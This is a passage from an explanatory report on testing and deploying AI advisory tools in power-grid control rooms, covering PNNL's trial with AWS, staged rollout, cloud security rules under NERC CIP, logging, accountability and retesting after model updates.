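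The right amount of advice also depends on the time available. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes two control-room sessions in which TenneT's operators explained their thinking aloud. It found that time pressure rises and uncertainty falls as an event approaches. The paper suggests a single plan in real time, a set of plans for later the same day, and a wider range of possibilities for the next day. For a sudden load loss, one short recommendation is therefore probably better than five with pros and cons, although the operator then has nothing to compare it with.

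### Whether PNNL is independent enough

PNNL will evaluate systems it helps build with AWS's tools and cloud, and Amazon's own data centers are among the loads that grid operators have to manage.

There is a good case that PNNL's role is a sufficient safeguard. PNNL is a national laboratory run by the nonprofit Battelle and funded mainly by the government, so it doesn't depend on sales of AWS software. It knows the control room and how to study people in it. It has also published disappointing results before. The 2009 report found no significant overall gain from PNNL's own displays, and the 2022 paper called ACAT "underperformant". PNNL used outside raters in the 2009 study. It also planned then to eventually open the test site to vendors' tools, and the AWS project fits that plan.

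PNNL's arrangement is ordinary in that developers commonly test their own grid tools. Argonne National Laboratory tested its own GridMind, and TenneT employees helped evaluate GridOptions.

But the earlier trials involved PNNL's own tools, and no large company had a stake in the outcome. A partner can influence a trial even if no one hides a bad result. The developers might fix the tool after seeing a difficult scenario, or the team might compare the tool with an ordinary language model that is easy to beat. AWS may also control the logs that show which version of the tool was running. PNNL hasn't said whether AWS can review or delay publication.

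Amazon's data centers also create a possible conflict of interest. A successful trial could support the argument that operators can manage sudden load changes with better software, which might weaken the case for expensive ride-through equipment at data centers. There is no sign that Amazon has made this argument. The tool might also have to recommend which data centers return to the grid first, and some of them could belong to Amazon or its competitors. Researchers can test for favoritism by swapping the owners' names in a scenario and checking whether the order changes.

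PNNL's record makes it unlikely that the laboratory would hide a clear failure, but it is less of a safeguard against the many small choices that can make a mediocre tool look good. To guard against those, the team needs people who had no role in building the tool. Outside operators could write the final scenarios and score the results. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) offers a possible model because it applies a regulated assessment framework to AI agents.

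Publication would settle much of the remaining doubt if it included:

- a protocol dated before the first session, with the main measure and the result that would count as failure
- the source of funding and any right AWS has to review, edit or delay the findings
- the exact versions of the tool and of the language model in the comparison arm
- every run, including crashes, timeouts and sessions that a crew abandoned
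- anonymized logs and the retired scenarios, so that others can rescore the trial

Outsiders could use the protocol to check whether the team changed its goals after seeing the results, and the logs to check the scoring. Neither would prove the scenarios were hard enough. Another laboratory or a utility would have to test that by running the same version of the tool on events PNNL and AWS had never seen.

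## Moving a tested tool into a working control room

A trial result applies to one version of a tool working with one simulator's data, so a utility that wants to use the tool on the live grid also needs evidence from its own control room. Participants at a transatlantic meeting of utility organizations named trusted data, secure deployment, validation, workforce readiness and regulatory confidence as conditions for adopting AI, according to *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service* from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative.

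To meet these conditions, an advisory tool has to use the utility's own equipment names, line limits and breaker positions. It should receive a copy of the control system's readings over a one-way link, so that neither an error nor an intruder can operate a breaker through the tool. The ordinary alarms, displays and procedures must keep working without it, and anyone on shift should be able to turn it off.

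### Four stages of live use

A utility could introduce the tool in stages, giving it more influence only as the evidence improves.

| Stage | What operators see | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing, while engineers record the advice | Good trial results, and sound advice on the utility's own past events |
| Advice on request | An answer when they ask for one | Months of silent running, with an explanation for every harmful recommendation |
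| Unprompted advice | Warnings and suggestions | A low false-alarm rate on live data, and crews who catch planted errors |
| Automatic action | A report of what the tool has done | Tests on real equipment, and limits that keep a wrong action from doing serious harm |

During silent running, engineers should save the state of the grid when the tool gives advice and test that advice in a power-flow solver, as well as counting how often the tool agrees with the operator. Suppose the tool recommends moving 60 MW to bus 2 in the three-bus network, but the operator moves 75 MW. Line 1–3 then carries 175 MW, which doesn't show whether moving 60 MW would have worked. The solver calculates that the line would have carried 180 MW, exactly its limit, so both actions were acceptable, but the tool's left no margin.

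Silent running will reveal false alarms and data problems, but it may not include a single large load loss. If a region averages two a year, at random times, there is a 37 percent chance that six months will pass without one. Evidence about those events still has to come mainly from the simulator.

Advice on request suits slower work, such as planning how load should return or reviewing a request to take a line out of service. Operators have time to check the answer, and the tool doesn't interrupt them. But operators won't ask about a problem they haven't noticed.

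Unprompted advice can fill that gap, but false alarms become the main concern. Silent running makes them easy to measure, because the tool can record every warning it would have given. The utility could then switch on one type of warning at a time.

Letting the tool act automatically would require far more evidence. A tool that acted ten times a day would act about 36,500 times in ten years. To show with 95 percent confidence that it would average less than one harmful action in that time, engineers would need about 110,000 independent test runs with no harmful actions. Software could simulate that many runs, but the results would depend on data center load models that nobody has shown to be accurate.

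Restricting what the tool can do is safer. For example, it might choose which of three capacitor banks to disconnect while separate protection equipment keeps voltage within limits. Sandia National Laboratories, also part of the Energy Department, is testing AI controls that coordinate inverters, batteries and solar equipment, as described in *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*. Controls like these are better suited to acting automatically than a language model whose advice takes several seconds to check.

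### What runs on site and what runs in the cloud

PNNL has not said how it will divide the work in its hybrid cloud. For live use, the utility should keep on site whatever operators need to judge a recommendation: the readings, the network model, the power-flow solver, the checks on line limits and a copy of the log. Amazon's data centers could run the large language model and slower jobs, such as simulating thousands of possible failures overnight. If the tool used AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, they would also need a connection to AWS, because they are part of a cloud service.

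A lost connection can leave dangerous advice on the screen. Suppose the data center in the three-bus network draws 240 MW. Line 1–3 carries 160 MW, so the tool correctly reports that no action is needed. The connection then fails, and the data center's demand rises to 300 MW. Line 1–3 now carries 200 MW, 20 MW over its limit, but the screen still shows "no action needed".

The tool should therefore remove its advice after a set time and show that the connection is down. The on-site solver can keep checking line limits while operators go back to their usual displays and procedures. When the connection returns, the tool should discard any unanswered requests, because the answers would describe a grid that has changed. It should treat a very slow connection the same way.

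Emergencies make such a failure more likely. A storm can bring down communications lines along with power lines, and an attacker may cut the connection. The cloud provider's data centers may also be among the loads that have just switched to backup power. Their servers would normally keep running, but the utility shouldn't rely on that.

Al-Refai and colleagues describe the useful safety engineering principle that a system should detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for and fall back to a safe mode. PNNL could test this by cutting the connection during a storm scenario without telling the crew. A smaller language model on site could take over, but it would need its own trial.

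### What NERC's security standards allow

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory cybersecurity rules for the grid. They sort systems into low, medium and high impact, with stricter rules for higher levels. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, explains that the rules require utilities to identify and protect individual devices. That doesn't fit a cloud service, which may run on machines the customer can't identify. Folkerth is on the team drafting new rules but writes in a personal capacity.

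A consultant's post on Energy Central, *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, says that most medium- and high-impact systems can't currently use the cloud because they are subject to more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements, and a cloud provider can't supply the evidence of compliance. The post says the cloud can be used for low-impact control centers and for storing sensitive information about grid systems in a vendor's software. The consultant knew of only a few examples of either and blamed a lack of guidance from NERC.

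It is less clear whether the standards would treat an advisory tool as one of these systems. The existing definition depends partly on whether a system could affect the grid within 15 minutes. In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, Alrich considers this test valid for cloud services too. A tool that reviews next week's outage requests would probably not meet the test, but one that recommends voltage changes after a load transfer might, because operators could act on its advice within minutes.

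Even a silent tool would probably receive sensitive system information. Texas RE's *Grid Transformation* lists two requirements for keeping such information in the cloud, one on protecting it (CIP-011-3, R1) and one on controlling access to it (CIP-004-6, R6).

NERC is trying to accommodate cloud services in its standards through Project 2023-09. In mid-2025, the drafting team was working on an additional standard, CIP-016. NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting* (2025) lists questions still open that July, including how a cloud provider would notify a utility and how to keep the process traceable. The team changed its approach in August because the plan would have required too many changes to the existing standards.

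In December 2025 the team proposed a separate "100-series" of standards. A utility could keep following the existing rules for systems with no cloud component, but any system with one would have to follow the new series. This would include a hybrid tool if it counted as a covered system. The new rules would set security objectives, and each utility would write a plan explaining how it meets them. According to Folkerth, about 85 companies commented and most comments were positive, though some companies wanted field trials before final approval.

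*CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a set of NERC slides from July, shows that the project had moved from medium to high priority and that informal comments were open until 21 August. *NERC CIP 100 Series* (HSI, 2026), a vendor's guide, says the drafts posted for comment covered four of the standards and that a formal ballot was likely later in 2026. In March the team had been aiming for September.

As of August, utilities had no obligations under the new series of standards. NERC plans to write guidance on cloud providers only after the standards are complete and accepted, so large utilities may not have clear rules for a live hybrid tool until well after PNNL's trial.

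The on-site part may be easier. Eleven revised standards on virtualization, which lets one physical computer run several simulated ones, take effect on 1 July 2028. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) says utilities may adopt them early.

PNNL's simulated control room doesn't operate the grid, so the laboratory may be able to test a hybrid system that a large utility couldn't yet use for live operations. It would be worth running some sessions with a version that works entirely on site. If that version did almost as well, utilities could use it without waiting for the new cloud rules.

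The Energy Department published voluntary guidance on cloud security on 1 December 2026, and AWS and PNNL took part in the work. According to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), the first step ends in a formal decision on whether to go ahead, and deciding to change nothing is legitimate. But the guidance isn't meant for regulatory use and its main text mentions the CIP standards only once, so following it would not settle whether a live tool complies with those standards.

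NERC has also surveyed the industry about 21 emerging security risks. Respondents ranked a compromised cloud environment eighth, manipulation of large loads 13th and attacks on AI tools 18th. The lower rankings may be unreliable, because 43 of the 88 responses showed fatigue with the length of the list.

### Who decides and who answers for bad advice

Under NERC's reliability standards, transmission operators and reliability coordinators can issue operating instructions, and the people who do this in real time must be NERC-certified. Software can't be certified, so a recommendation to move 60 MW has no authority until an operator adopts it. If the operator then phones a power plant, the tool shouldn't change the number on the screen during the call.

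The operator who sees a tool's advice may not control the equipment. On 22 July, PJM's control center ordered generators to reduce output, but the capacitor banks were on Dominion's network. If a tool at PJM recommended disconnecting one of those banks, PJM would have to ask Dominion to do it. Neither company's operators can reconnect a data center's servers to the grid without the customer. The tool should show who has authority over each proposed action, or its plan may take longer to carry out than operators expect.

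Regulators will generally hold the utility responsible for what its operators do, whoever supplied the software. The utility's contract with the vendor determines whether it can recover losses. A named engineer at the utility should approve the rules and line limits, and the vendor should have to report faults and planned changes. Managers need to review accepted advice as carefully as rejected advice. If they only question operators who reject the tool's advice, operators will learn that accepting it is safer for their careers.

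### What to log

Many utilities may be unable to investigate a bad recommendation afterward. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, an October article in the trade publication Utility Dive, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who said most utilities would be unable to establish "what an AI system read, what it did and why." This is one expert's judgment, not a survey finding, but the article also reports that AI outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

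Running the same question again won't necessarily recreate the answer. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that an AI system's behavior depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on a model that may respond differently each time. The utility therefore has to save what actually happened:

- the readings the tool received, with their times
- the versions of the language model, network model, line limits and rules
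- the full text sent to the language model, including any procedures the tool retrieved
- every call to a solver or checker, with the inputs, the result and any error
- the exact advice on the operator's screen and when it appeared
- what the operator did, and why if the operator rejected the advice

Storage shouldn't be an obstacle, since a snapshot of 100,000 readings takes 1.6 MB if each value and its time together take 16 bytes. Al-Refai and colleagues also call for tamper-evident logs. One way is to give each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that the code no longer matches if someone changes the earlier entry.

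The utility can test its log by choosing a recommendation at random each month and asking an engineer who wasn't on shift to explain it from the records alone.

### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list within 60 days every use of AI in their operations, and to disclose their AI policies. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission's concerns include false outputs, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness".

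The commission's definition of an AI system includes software that makes recommendations, so an advisory tool would count even if it could not operate equipment. The commission will compare the utilities' policies with common frameworks for managing AI. As reported, the order requires inventories and policies, so a utility could comply without showing that any tool gives good advice, although Utility Dive calls it an audit in its headline. A complete list would still help regulators find the tools that need closer testing.

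### Retesting after a change

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a vendor's model update can alter how a tool behaves without affecting the baseline that utilities keep under CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes. The utility might then never detect the change in its normal review. The contract should specify a fixed model version and require the vendor to give notice before replacing it.

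Before switching to a new language model, the utility should repeat the old test scenarios, add some that neither version has been tested on, and run both versions silently on the same live data. The new model can have a higher average score and still fail scenarios that the old one handled. If the old model handled 290 of 300 scenarios and the new one handles 294, engineers still need to examine any scenario that only the old model got right. The new version should stay in silent running until they have done so.

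Rules are easier to compare because a logic solver can search for cases where the old and new versions disagree. Suppose an engineer lowers the limit on line 1–3 from 180 to 170 MW. The old rule accepts moving 60 MW or more to bus 2 and the new one requires at least 90, so the solver will find disagreements between 60 and 90 MW. The engineer can confirm that this change was intended. If the solver also finds a disagreement about line 2–3, the edit has changed something it shouldn't have.

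Changes to the instructions, retrieved documents or network model can also alter the tool's advice. Fixing a typo may require only a few tests, but the tool should return to the first stage after a change of language model or solver.

### Live use so far

TenneT's day-ahead planning tool, GridOptions, is one of the clearest documented cases of AI advice in a working control room. The published 2025 test measured task completion, trust and workload, but not whether the tool reduced TenneT's overloads or costs. It also provides little evidence of how an AI adviser would perform in the minutes after a sudden load loss.

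Daily use of AI in grid operations is still uncommon. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an international survey in which 23 percent of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as load forecasting, while 70 percent reported using it for asset management and planning. Operators were skeptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred it as an adviser. In New York, Con Edison's stated uses for AI are customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. None of these requires a language model to guide an operator through an emergency.

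### Caution and the cost of delay

Utilities have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Following a bad recommendation can cut off customers or damage equipment, and the benefit of good advice may be hard to prove. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also warns that AI tools can be hard to verify and could make reliability problems worse.

But if every utility waits, no one gathers the evidence that would justify using a tool. Roberts (2026), in *Why can't utilities innovate?*, describes an industry in which every company wants to be the third to adopt a new technology, so useful tools stay in pilots. Quinn Nakayama of the California utility PG&E has proposed paying someone to go first. In E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient*, advocates of the technology complain that regulators have rejected new tools for years and discouraged utilities from pursuing them. One of these advocates founded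 a company that connects the technology's suppliers with customers.

The cost of delaying a tool like the one PNNL is testing is hard to estimate. CSIS says congestion on transmission lines costs the United States more than $20 billion a year, but the remedy it suggests, adjusting line limits to the weather, has little to do with advice during an emergency. The July event doesn't provide an estimate either, because PJM recovered well within its time limit and nobody has shown that a tool could have prevented the second loss of load.

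The argument about delay is therefore a better reason to start silent running early than to skip stages. During silent running, operators wouldn't rely on the tool, and the utility could begin measuring false alarms and data errors on its own grid. Running the tool entirely on site would also avoid most of the uncertainty about cloud rules. If public money paid the first utility to do this, a condition of the funding should be publishing the results, including any bad advice from the tool, so that other utilities can learn from them.
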